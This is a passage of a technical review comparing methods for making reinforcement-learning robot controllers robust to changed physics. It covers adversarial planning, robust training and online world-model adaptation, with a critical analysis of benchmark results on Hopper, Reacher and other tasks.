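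The ablation does not prove this explanation, because truncation also makes the planner less pessimistic. Stopping most rollouts after one or two steps, instead of always running five, might have restored performance for that reason alone. Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius with truncation switched on, so a planner without truncation might also have done better with a smaller radius. Their planner without an adversary also truncates rollouts, so a run with neither adversary nor truncation would show whether ordinary planning on Reacher already exploits the model. A run with a shorter fixed depth would show how much of the benefit comes from applying fewer shifts.

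### Depth and radius on the Hopper

On the Hopper, longer rollouts made the planner more robust to changes in torso mass and friction, up to about 70 steps, beyond which errors grew sharply.

Janner and colleagues found the MBPO model accurate enough for much longer rollouts on the same robot. Training with 200-step rollouts still worked, though less well than with shorter ones, and only 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Herremans and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings, so their shorter limit of 70 steps probably reflects how the planner uses the model. In MBPO's rollouts, the policy reacts to each predicted state and can correct a small error before it grows. The planner fixes its sampled actions in advance, and the adversary adds a new error at every step. Janner and colleagues also replayed a fixed sequence of 450 real actions in the model 1,000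 times, and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared. If an error grows 5% per step, it is more than four times as large after 70 steps as after 40.

The Hopper's truncation threshold should have ended these rollouts before their errors exploded. If the threshold was already at 5.0 when Herremans and colleagues tried these depths, either it was too loose to catch the errors or the networks' predictions were wrong in similar ways. They report no Hopper test without truncation, so it is unclear whether truncation helps there.

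The limit may come partly from the design of the networks. Ni and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size. This caps the length of each predicted step, so a rollout's drift can grow at most in proportion to its number of steps. On HalfCheetah, predictions without layer normalization diverged after around 10 steps. It has to be added before the world model is trained, so it would not help an existing agent, but it adds little overhead when training a new one.

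Herremans and colleagues found that radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked on the Hopper, but performance declined at 0.12, twice the value they used. The usable range is encouragingly wide for a setting that engineers must choose by hand, though it doesn't extend far above that value. The curves for depth and radius have no confidence intervals, so small differences between settings may be noise.

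Depth and radius both control how much pessimism a plan accumulates, but Herremans and colleagues report no test that separates their effects. With a slope of 5 at every step, 40 shifts of 0.06 deduct about 9.8 points, and 20 shifts of 0.12 deduct about 10.8. If only total pessimism mattered, the shorter rollouts would work equally well with half the computation. If they did worse, that would suggest the benefit comes from looking further ahead, or from reaching dangerous states in many small steps instead of a few large ones.

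### Penalizing uncertainty in familiar physics

Evers and colleagues tested whether a planner should avoid plans whose scores vary across its networks. They subtracted $\beta$ times the estimated standard error from each plan's score, computing that error from all eight pairings of four dynamics networks with two value networks.

Evers and colleagues apply this penalty mainly when the agent replans from stored states to produce new training targets for its policy. It helped on tasks where an episode can end early, for example because a walking humanoid falls, but not on the others. On one walking task, $\beta=10$ worked best, and $\beta=30$ was still better than no penalty. On four humanoid tasks, they also applied the penalty while the agent was acting, in both training and evaluation, but this brought no further gain.

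Ni and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Without a penalty on uncertain rewards, their average score on the 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. Small penalties barely changed it (79.8 and 80.4), while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, however, and on one Hopper dataset adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Differences in setup may explain why ignoring uncertainty was disastrous in the Reacher ablation but not on the humanoid. Evers and colleagues' humanoid agent planned only six steps ahead, had no adversary pushing its predictions off the data, and already averaged over its ensemble. It also kept learning, so when it acted on a mistaken plan during training, the real outcome became new data that could correct the mistake. The plans it made from stored states were never carried out, so they got no such correction, and a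 frozen agent never gets it for any plan. Evers and colleagues tested only under the training physics, so their result doesn't show what would happen on a robot with a heavier torso. It does suggest that a planner with short rollouts and no adversary can do without an uncertainty penalty while the physics stay familiar.

### Failures that the model cannot represent

Keeping an adversary within what the model has learned has a drawback, clearest in models that generate video. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches such models for bad outcomes of a robot's planned actions. A diffusion model turns random noise into a video step by step. If the actions and starting images are fixed, the initial noise determines the video, so changing the noise changes the predicted future. The user describes a failure in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A second model takes the video and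 the description as input and scores how well they match, and gradient steps adjust the noise to raise that score.

The noise can have nearly a million dimensions, and unrestricted steps soon lead to noise that random sampling would never produce and to implausible videos. Seo and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the noise similar to a random sample. It holds the noise vector's length close to the square root of the number of dimensions, about 960 for their driving model, and penalizes correlations and repeating patterns. The ball and the truncation rule in Herremans and colleagues' planner have much the same purpose.

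They tested the term on a simulated car whose steering reverses at random 20% of the time. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences could lead to a crash. With the term, the search found most of the possible crashes and raised few false alarms, whereas without it the search predicted crashes for many safe sequences. On a robot arm, the full method detected 94% of real task failures, compared with 54% for random sampling.

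Seo and colleagues then tried to produce collisions with two versions of the driving model, only one of which had been trained on collision videos. The other version could not generate a collision even when they steered the noise towards one, and its steered samples matched the description less well than random samples from the collision-trained version. An outcome counts as plausible here only if the model has learned to generate it, so this kind of search can make an action look safe because the relevant failure was missing from the training data.

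An adversary that shifts states directly is less restricted, since it can put the Hopper anywhere inside the ball, even in states the model would not have predicted, but the model still determines what happens next. MBPO trains its model on everything the agent has experienced, including the many falls of its early policies, so falling is well represented in the data, though a foot that keeps sliding on a wet floor may not be. The adversary can push the Hopper into the first moment of a slide, but the model then predicts the next step as if the floor had its usual grip. The slide continues only if the adversary recreates it at every step, which it will do only if sliding is the worst direction available according to the nominal value function.

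## Simulation results with and without an adversary

The adversarial planner differs from the trained policy in two ways, either of which could make a robot more robust. It searches for a better action at every step instead of taking the one the policy proposes, and it scores each plan on predictions worsened by the adversary. To separate the two effects, Herremans and colleagues also tested the planner without an adversary (plain MPC). Comparing plain MPC with the policy shows the effect of planning, and comparing the adversarial planner with plain MPC shows the effect of the adversary.

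### Hopper and Reacher

Herremans and colleagues report the returns only in plots and describe the effects in words. On both robots, the adversarial planner lost less return than the policy whenever they changed a single parameter. It also beat the policy when two parameters changed at once.

On the Hopper, plain MPC, which plans without the adversary, did little for robustness, and most of the gain came from adding the adversary. On Reacher, plain MPC already made the arm considerably more robust, and the adversary added to that. The tests with two changed parameters did not include plain MPC, so they cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the adversary. This matters most for Reacher, where planning alone might explain much of the improvement.

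Planning alone can help because its search can find a better action than the policy's wherever the policy is imperfect. Replanning gives the robot no new feedback, since the policy also reads the robot's state at every step, and the planner's world model is as wrong about the new physics as the policy is. The search may have had more room to improve the policy on Reacher, where agents trained for 15,000 steps (300 episodes), than on the Hopper, where they trained for 125,000. Herremans and colleagues found 15,000 steps enough, but a search could still improve such a policy under the nominal physics, which would raise the whole curve without flattening it.

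The planner's settings may also have hurt plain MPC's performance on the Hopper. The 40-step rollouts suit the adversary because they allow more adversarial shifts, but plain MPC gets the added model error without those shifts. Herremans and colleagues report no separate tuning for plain MPC. With rollouts of three or five steps, it might have done better, and less of the gain would then be due to the adversary. Plain MPC did well on Reacher, where the rollouts are only five steps deep.

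A smaller uncertainty is whether the policy sampled its actions in the experiments. In the paper's notation, it draws each action at random from its own distribution, which usually lowers a trained agent's return somewhat. If the experiments did the same, part of the planner's advantage could come from less random actions. Running the policy with its average action would rule this out.

### A planner without an adversary on 102 tasks

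Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, tested plain planning on far more tasks. They took trained TD-MPC2 agents, froze them and disturbed them in five ways at once:

- slight noise on every observation
- slight noise on every action
- one or two sudden kicks to the robot's velocity per episode
- gravity up to 5% stronger or weaker for the whole episode
- random forces on 15% of the steps

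Only the change in gravity resembles a heavier torso, in that it lasts for the whole episode. The observation noise does not change the physics. Goh and colleagues report results only for all five disturbances together, so their numbers measure robustness to disturbances in general more than robustness to changed dynamics.

They compared the full planner with two agents that react without planning. One is TD-MPC2's own policy, and the other is a small network trained on 500 recorded episodes per agent to imitate the planner's actions. The table gives averages before and after the disturbances.

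| Benchmark | Full planner | Its policy alone | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, 39 tasks (return, at most 1,000) | 820 → 616 | 560 → 390 | 623 → 405 |
| Meta-World, 50 tasks (success) | 84% → 51% | 82% → 49% | 87% → 47% |
| MyoSuite, 10 tasks (success) | 40% → 40% | 18% → 17% | 35% → 32% |

On DMControl, which consists mostly of simulated bodies that walk, swim or balance, the planner scored 260 points more than its own policy without disturbances and 226 more with them. Much of its lead under disturbance was therefore already present without it. However, the planner lost a smaller share of its return (25%) than the policy (30%) or the imitating network (35%). Its lead over the imitating network grew slightly, from 197 points to 211.

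The lead over the policy is also little evidence that planning would improve MBPO's policy as much, because TD-MPC2's policy mainly supports the planner and is a weak agent on its own. It scored 560, below the 631 that Goh and colleagues list for soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains MBPO's policy. A planner has less room to improve a policy that learned to act on its own.

On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the disturbances greatly reduced the success rates of all three agents, and plain planning did not help against them. The planner's success rate was two percentage points higher than its policy's both with and without the disturbances. On MyoSuite, where simulated muscles move a hand, the disturbances barely lowered any agent's success rate. The planner succeeded more than twice as often as its policy in both conditions, so the large benefit of planning there was unrelated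 to the disturbances.

The fourth benchmark, ManiSkill2, has only four tasks, and Goh and colleagues had to drop one from the disturbed runs because of a fault in the simulator. On the remaining three, the planner's average fell from 78% without disturbances to 66% with them. Its overall average appears to rise from 65% to 66% only because the 65% includes the dropped task.

### Where the planner lost its points

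The planner lost more than half its return on nine of the 39 DMControl tasks, and these nine account for about 80% of its total drop in return. They are four versions of Reacher, four tasks that involve balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart, and one with a swimming fish. On the easiest Reacher task, the planner's return fell from 981 to 74, and the imitating network's fell from 933 to 82.

On the other 30 tasks, the planner's average fell from about 824 to 770, a loss of 7%. The imitating network's average fell from about 577 to 499, a loss of 14%, so the planner's lead grew from 247 points to 271. Choosing these tasks by the planner's own losses biases the comparison somewhat in the planner's favor. Still, plain planning seems to give some protection when the task remains achievable under the disturbance. Goh and colleagues don't report results by task for the policy alone, so this check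 can't be repeated for the comparison closest to the one by Herremans and colleagues.

Plain MPC helped on Reacher when Herremans and colleagues changed the damping and the gear ratio. Goh and colleagues used very different disturbances, which may explain why the Reacher results seem to conflict. They scaled the observation noise and velocity kicks to each robot, but gave the random forces the same upper limit everywhere. Such a force may overpower a light arm, and planning can't help if the motor is too weak to resist it.

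The Hopper results also suggest the opposite, that planning without an adversary can make a hopper more robust. Over DMControl's three hopper tasks, the planner lost about 6% of its return under the disturbances, while the imitating network lost about 15%. Herremans and colleagues may have found so little of this benefit because the benchmarks handle falls differently. A DMControl episode runs for a fixed time, so a hopper that falls can get up and earn more reward. In Gymnasium's version, a fall ends the episode, so a planner that takes one risk too many cannot correct it by replanning.

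### Planning only in unfamiliar states

Goh and colleagues' main aim was to save computation. Their system, Fast-TD-MPC, lets the imitating network act in familiar states and calls the planner in the others. A gate makes this decision at every step. TD-MPC2's encoder turns the observation into a list $z$ of 512 numbers, and the gate computes

$$g(z)=(z-\bar z)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z).$$

Here $\bar z$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states that the imitating network visited in 400 undisturbed episodes, with a small constant added to the variances. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds about 4 to the score in a direction with standard deviation 1, but only about 1 in a direction with standard deviation 2. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$,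 the planner takes over.

Goh and colleagues set $\tau$ from a further 100 episodes. With $\tau$ at the 90th percentile of the scores, the planner acted on 18% of the steps in undisturbed DMControl runs and on 45% in disturbed ones. The returns were 785 and 586, and the disturbed return was 95% of what the full planner achieved under disturbance. On Meta-World, disturbance raised the planner's share of the steps from 39% to 82%, but planning helped little, with a success rate of 49% against 47% for the imitating network alone.

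A simpler scheme, which used the planner on every second step, scored 813 without disturbances and 577 with them. The full planner, which ran on every step, scored 820 and 616. Planning on every step therefore added 7 points without disturbances and 39 with them. With three agents per task and ten episodes per agent, this pattern could be due to chance, but it is the most direct sign in these results that frequent replanning matters more when something pushes the robot off course.

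A test of the gate's distance measure gives similar evidence. Goh and colleagues tried a cheaper measure that ignores correlations between the 512 numbers. Under disturbance it called the planner less often and gave lower returns, with a p-value of 0.02. (That test pooled several threshold settings for each task, which are not independent, so the true evidence is weaker.)

Fast-TD-MPC uses its world model in unfamiliar states, whereas the truncation rule of Herremans and colleagues stops using the model there. Both rules can be sensible because they define "unfamiliar" differently. Fast-TD-MPC's gate compares a state with those that the imitating network normally visits. TD-MPC2's world model was trained on the agent's whole history, including its early failures, so it may be accurate in states that the imitating network has never encountered. A state that is new to both would still be a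 problem, and the gate does not test for it.

The gate would also miss some changes in the physics, because it reacts only once the robot has reached an unusual state. A Hopper with a heavier torso starts in a familiar posture, so the imitating network would keep control until the extra weight had pushed the robot into an unusual state.

### Replanning when the physics stay the same

Planning can also improve an agent in its nominal environment. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, measured such improvements on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets from simulated robots. (The machine learning conference ICLR lists the work for 2026 as *Model Predictive Control with Differentiable World Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.)

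Their method also looks ahead in a learned model, but it changes the policy as it goes. Before each action, it does the following:

1. Run the current policy for several steps in the world model, from the robot's actual state, under many different draws of random noise.
2. Add up the predicted rewards and a learned value for the last state, and average over the draws.
3. Compute how this average would change with each of the policy's parameters, by differentiating through the whole rollout.
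4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the average, then act with the updated policy.

The method changes the policy network and keeps the world model, the reward model and the value network fixed, so it is not inference-time robustification in the strict sense.

Without an adversary and under the same physics as in the data, the average score on 15 locomotion datasets rose from 93.9 for the trained policy to 98.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On six maze tasks for a four-legged robot, it rose from 77.6 to 85.1.

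Deb and colleagues also tested a version closer to ordinary MPC, which kept the policy fixed and used the same gradients to improve a sequence of actions. It averaged 94.3 on the locomotion datasets, against 99.7 for the method that updates the policy. The unmodified policy scored 93.9 in a different set of runs, which suggests that replanning with a frozen policy gained almost nothing. Because the runs differ, the true gain could be a little larger or smaller. Planning by sampling, as MPPI does, might also behave differently from planning by gradients.

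Results on the Hopper were again fragile. Raising the number of gradient steps per action from one to five cut the score on one of its datasets from 101.9 to 52.8. The extra steps did no harm on two other Hopper datasets and helped on most Walker2d datasets. Deb and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule that ends an episode after a fall, which turns a small deviation into a large loss, and to repeated optimization, which amplifies errors in the model and value estimates.

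This could also explain the main Hopper result. A plain planner that optimizes heavily in a slightly wrong model may choose movements with too little margin for error. The adversary penalizes those movements, so it could help by steering the search away from them even if the torso weighed the same as in training. Comparing the two planners at the training torso mass would show how much of the adversary's advantage comes from this effect.

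### When plain planning can be enough

Plain planning works better if its networks were trained on the new conditions. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner to a frozen policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The policy succeeds in 98.0% of trials on ten standard simulated kitchen tasks. Shifting the starting positions of the arm and the objects lowers its success rate to 72.6%.

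Their system uses a learned value to judge how much of the task remains. If the robot seems to have lost ground, the planner searches the world model for a short correction, carries it out and returns control to the policy. Success rose to 81.5%, which recovers about a third of the drop in success. But the value network and the world model both learned from 200 runs per task with the same kind of shifted starts, and the physics did not change. A planner for a robot that meets an unknown load has neither advantage.

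*Inherently Robust Control Through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* argues more generally that robustness does not require an adversary. It combines planning in a model with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and argues that each should provide robustness on its own. The plain MPC of Herremans and colleagues resembles this combination because it uses soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method. It was not robust enough on their Hopper task, but their Reacher results fit the argument better.

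### Weaknesses of the main comparison

The evidence for the adversary itself comes mainly from one robot. Herremans and colleagues describe Hopper and Reacher as benchmarks of limited complexity and leave larger problems to future work. The DMControl tasks that Goh and colleagues used include a simulated dog with 223 observation dimensions and 38 action dimensions. No one has reported how this adversary performs on a body that complex.

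The planner with an adversary may have a further advantage, because Herremans and colleagues appear to have tuned its radius using measured robustness. Plain MPC is the same planner with a radius of zero. If they tuned on the same physical changes as in the final tests, they would almost always find some radius that scored at least as well as zero, even if the adversary had no real effect. A wide range of radii worked on the Hopper, which makes a lucky setting less likely but does not remove the bias.

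The paper could also test whether the direction of the shifts matters by adding a planner that shifts its predictions by the same distance in random directions, rather than in directions chosen to lower the value. If this planner did as well as the adversarial one, the benefit would come from planning with noisy predictions, and the gradient search would be unnecessary.

The largest omission is an agent with robust training. Herremans and colleagues based their altered environments on those of Zhou and colleagues (2024), who had also developed a robust training method. An agent trained with that method, or with Herremans and colleagues' own 2024 method, would have been a natural fourth curve in the plots. Without such an agent, the experiment shows that adversarial planning improves on an ordinary policy, but not how much of the benefit of robust training it can provide.

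## Results from robust training and from online adaptation

The two main alternatives to adversarial rollouts are robust training, which trains the policy's networks to favor cautious actions, and online adaptation, which corrects the networks after the robot encounters the new physics. Herremans and colleagues tested their planner only on Hopper and Reacher, while researchers have tested both alternatives on more tasks.

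### Adversaries that push or take the controls

Pinto and colleagues' adversarial network, trained on the Hopper, learned to push horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, the network pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction. A slippery floor also reduces friction, which helps explain why a policy trained against these pushes can cope with less grip.

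Adversarial training did little harm to performance under normal physics. The best adversarially trained Hopper policy scored 3,590, against 3,614 for the best ordinary one. On HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policy scored higher, at 5,444 against 5,093.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), the adversary acts through the robot's own motors, so nobody has to choose where on the body it may push. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$, which resembles an occasional shove. In the other, the motors always receive a blend, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar a$ the adversary's. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the policy outputs a torque of 1 and the adversary outputs −1, the joint gets 0.8, as if the motor were 20% weaker. Making a mass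 on a frictionless track 25% heavier would also reduce its acceleration by 20%, and Tessler and colleagues likewise associate the blended version with uncertainty about mass.

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on the Hopper and used the same settings for the other tasks. In most of their simulated tasks, both versions beat ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. The replacement version failed on the inverted pendulum, where it did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the settings may not have suited that task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

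Another experiment used the adversary only in the learning updates, not while collecting the training data. The blended version kept most of its benefit, but the replacement version lost it. So for at least some adversaries, training doesn't require attacking the real robot.

### Training in a worsened world model

Robust MBPO (RMBPO), a 2024 method from Herremans and colleagues, puts the adversary entirely inside the world model. The ordinary world model $p_\theta$ learns from real transitions as before. A second network, the auxiliary model $g_\psi$, takes the state, the action, and the mean and spread that $p_\theta$ predicts, and outputs a new mean and spread. The policy then learns from rollouts of the auxiliary model. In the simulated Hopper, the auxiliary model made the torso rotate faster and the leg joints move more slowly.

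The auxiliary model's loss has two parts:

$$J_g(\psi)=\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g_\psi\,\Vert\,p_\theta)+\eta\,\ln g_\psi(s',r\mid s,a,p_\theta)\cdot\mathrm{sg}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first part keeps the new prediction close to the old one. The second lowers the probability of a transition more when its value is higher. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the gradient, so the update changes the prediction but not the value estimate. The constant $\eta$ sets the trade-off between staying close to the old prediction and reducing value.

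The expected gradient of this loss equals that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\Vert p)+\eta\,\mathbb E_g[V]$, which is smallest when $g$ is proportional to $p\,e^{-\eta V}$. If $p$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the value rises linearly with slope $k$, the optimal $g$ is $p$ shifted down by $\eta k\sigma^2$. The adversary can therefore change predictions substantially where the world model predicts a wide spread, but has almost no effect where the spread is narrow. With $\eta=0.3$ and $k=5$, the shift is 0.015 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.00015 when $\sigma$ is 0.01.

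Herremans and colleagues add a little random noise to every action because their uncertainty set would not otherwise be well defined, a familiar weakness of Kullback-Leibler sets. The post-hoc planner's ball does not require this noise.

$\eta$ also needs tuning. They used 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.004 for the Hopper and 0.001 for Walker2d, a 300-fold range. They suspect that the best value depends on the size of the state space but did not investigate this.

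In return, RMBPO avoids a theoretical problem of the post-hoc planner, whose adversary ranks states by a value function that does not account for later interference. RMBPO's value function learns from the worsened rollouts, so it includes the effects of later interference, and the adversary's target improves as the value function does. The policy can also develop a more careful gait over many thousands of updates, whereas a planner has to find each cautious movement afresh within a fraction of a second of simulated time.

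The 2024 experiments compared three RMBPO agents per task with three MBPO agents. RMBPO did better in most tests of changed mass and friction on the pendulum, Hopper and Walker2d, and also when the action noise was stronger than in training. Its results often fell between those of ordinary methods and those of Pinto and colleagues' adversary, which Herremans and colleagues expected because RMBPO cannot interfere with the simulator itself.

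The later version, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting* (ICML 2026), gives stronger evidence because Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis changed two physical parameters at once and compared RMBPO with other robust methods. They report that RMBPO matched or beat those methods on a variety of locomotion tasks and always needed less data. It also had fewer low-return episodes than MBPO, but its return under normal physics was sometimes lower.

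### A bound that counts pessimism as error

The ICML version also extends Janner and colleagues' bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model. Written in the same form as before, it is

$$G(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat G_{\mathrm{aux}}(\pi)-\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{aux}}+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big).$$

$G(\pi)$ is the return in the nominal environment, and $\hat G_{\mathrm{aux}}(\pi)$ is the return in the worsened model. The new term, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aux}}$, is the maximum over time steps of the average total variation distance between the worsened model and the ordinary one, where each average is over the states visited at that step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence bounds this distance from above, so keeping the first part of the loss small also keeps $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aux}}$ small.

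The bound limits how much pessimism can reduce the return in the nominal environment, but it gives no guarantee for a heavier torso. It is also extremely loose. In the example with $\eta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the shift of 0.015 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound subtracts nearly 1,200 points for this shift alone, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is loose partly because it counts the auxiliary model's deliberate pessimism as an error that might have made $\hat G_{\mathrm{aux}}$ too high, when the pessimism is meant to make it too low.

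### Keeping within safety limits

The most informative numbers on robust training come from Queeney and colleagues, who measured safety separately from reward. Their five tasks, from the Real-World RL Suite, were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a walker and a quadruped each walk and run. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step earns up to 1 point of reward, and each step that breaks a safety constraint adds 1 to the cost. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is at most 100. They trained five agents per task and method for a million steps, then tested them across a range of changed physics.

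Their method trains two extra networks that alter the robot's recorded transitions. One network searches for next states with low future reward, and the other for next states with high future cost. The method uses the altered transitions only to train the value estimates, so the robot never experiences them. On average, the networks may change the predicted movement in each dimension by about 2%.

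The table gives the results over all tasks and test conditions. Reward and cost are relative to an ordinary safe reinforcement learning agent.

| Training method | Policies within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered transitions (Queeney and colleagues) | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
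| Adversary replaces 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The two adversarial rows use the replacement method of Tessler and colleagues, with an adversary that tries to raise the cost. At 10%, this method was as safe as altering the transitions but earned less reward than ordinary training. On the quadruped tasks, its policies had almost no cost once trained, but they had the highest costs of any method during training because the adversary kept interfering with the robot.

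Domain randomization earned the most reward. It had a large advantage because its training covered half of the test conditions, yet nearly a quarter of its policies still broke the safety limit. Queeney and colleagues attribute these violations to training for good average performance, which lets an agent accept failures in a few conditions if it does well in the rest. When they randomized a different parameter from the one that changed in the tests, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Randomizing friction may therefore help very little if the load changes instead.

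Altering the transitions required no guess about which parameter would change. It usually lowered the reward in the nominal environment, and the average of 1.06 comes from gains under changed physics. It is unclear why such a small budget helped, because many of the altered robots probably lay outside the uncertainty set, as a 25% heavier sliding mass would, and the formal guarantee would then not apply to them. The gains more likely arose because small alterations taught the agents to keep a margin that also helped against larger changes.

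Post-hoc planning lacks evidence of this kind. Herremans and colleagues measured their planner's return, but a planner that raises the return could still break a safety limit more often.

### Rare trajectories and difficult simulators

Two recent methods worsen the training data in other ways. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the world model. The model generates a whole trajectory at once, in $N$ denoising steps, so it doesn't feed each predicted state back in to get the next. The method, AD-RRL, pushes every denoising step towards a lower predicted return and trains the policy on the resulting trajectories.

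The aim is to train on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, say the worst 5%. Averaging over that fraction is equivalent to letting an adversary make any trajectory up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. The adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory, where a rectangular adversary gets a new one at every step, so it can't afford to make everything go wrong all the time. If the noise at a denoising step has variance $\beta$, the published formula gives each push a length of

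$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}},$$

however steep the predicted return is.

Foffano and colleagues state that these pushes never make a trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. That can't be exactly right, because the formula fixes the ratio between the new and old probability densities only at the new centre, and when a bell curve shifts, that ratio keeps growing in the direction of the shift. The method favours bad trajectories but only roughly matches the worst 5%.

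Training AD-RRL for robustness did not reduce its performance under nominal physics on most tasks. Its closest comparison is PolyGRAD, the same kind of diffusion agent without adversarial guidance.

| Return under nominal physics | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −3.97 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.48 |
| PPO, an ordinary model-free method | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.17 |
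| PPO with domain randomization | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.80 |

Foffano and colleagues then changed masses, friction, gravity and motor gears, and report that AD-RRL did better than the other methods in most environments. On the Hopper, it scored slightly below PolyGRAD before the changes but held up better as the physics changed, which is good evidence of robustness. On the walker, it was already 869 points ahead before the changes, so a higher score there partly reflects a better initial policy. AD-RRL's performance still fell under extreme changes. Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because the diffusion model rarely generates trajectories that would be implausible under the training physics.

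One of the baselines may also have been unusually weak. The adversarial method M2TD3 scored only 362 on the nominal Hopper here, but it averaged 1,193 over a range of altered Hoppers in the tests by Zouitine and colleagues.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) introduces RAPO, a method that trains with an ensemble of simulators that differ in mass, friction and similar parameters, and adds two kinds of pessimism.

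The first concerns single steps. RAPO samples several next states and replaces their average value with a soft minimum,

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-\eta V(s')}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the Kullback-Leibler budget. With the best possible $\eta$, this equals the worst case within the budget. Searching for that $\eta$ at every step would be slow, so a network learns to predict it from the state and action.

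The second kind of pessimism concerns the choice of simulator. RAPO gives simulator $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $h_k$ is the policy's estimated value in that simulator. If three simulators have values of 10, 9 and 6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, their weights are about 10%, 16% and 74%. Domain randomization would give each a third. Training concentrates on the simulators that the policy handles worst but still includes the others.

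Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 metre cable, with random forces up to twice as strong as in training.

| Method | Tracking error, training range | Tracking error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
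| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' adversary | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in the training range and did far better outside it. The errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but neither 12% nor 16% of 20 is a whole number, so either the count or the percentages must be wrong. Even if RAPO really had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could be more than 10%.

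The Walker2d experiments varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from 80% to 120% of normal in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. RAPO's performance stayed close to PPO's inside the training range and declined much less outside it. Removing either kind of pessimism made RAPO less robust, and removing both caused the steepest drop.

### Correcting the world model from experience

Unlike these methods, which all prepare for physics that may never occur, an adaptive agent learns from the physics it encounters. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an agent that plans from camera images with three networks. An encoder turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, a predictor estimates how the robot's actions will change that list, and a reward head estimates how well the task is going. After training, JEPA-TTT freezes the encoder and the reward head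 and continues to update only the predictor.

The procedure needs no reward and no adversary:

1. The planner samples 256 action sequences, each covering 25 steps, scores them with the predictor and the reward head, and improves the sequences over six rounds.
2. The robot carries out the first five actions.
3. The encoder turns the new images into the lists that the predictor should have predicted.
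4. The agent stores these examples and, once enough new ones have arrived, draws 64 stored examples and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared prediction error.

Freezing the encoder gives the predictor a stable target. If the encoder also changed, the meaning of the 192 numbers could drift, and the reward head would no longer predict reward correctly from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight changes in dynamics over four tasks, including Reacher and a robot arm that moves a cube. Planning improved on all eight. After 500 episodes, the error in predictions five blocks of actions ahead had fallen by 83% on average. The mean task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.267 with the frozen predictor to 0.678. The second figure somewhat overstates the method's performance because it uses the best of ten evaluations during the run. The average over the whole run, including the early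 episodes, was 0.571, more than double the frozen predictor's score. On six of the eight changes, the adapted agent came close to or slightly beat a model trained from the start on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics.

A cautious planner would fail under many of these changes. In one, the robot's actions pushed in a rotated direction. To represent this rotation, an adversary that shifts each prediction by a small distance would need a radius so large that no plan would look acceptable, so the planner has to learn the new direction instead.

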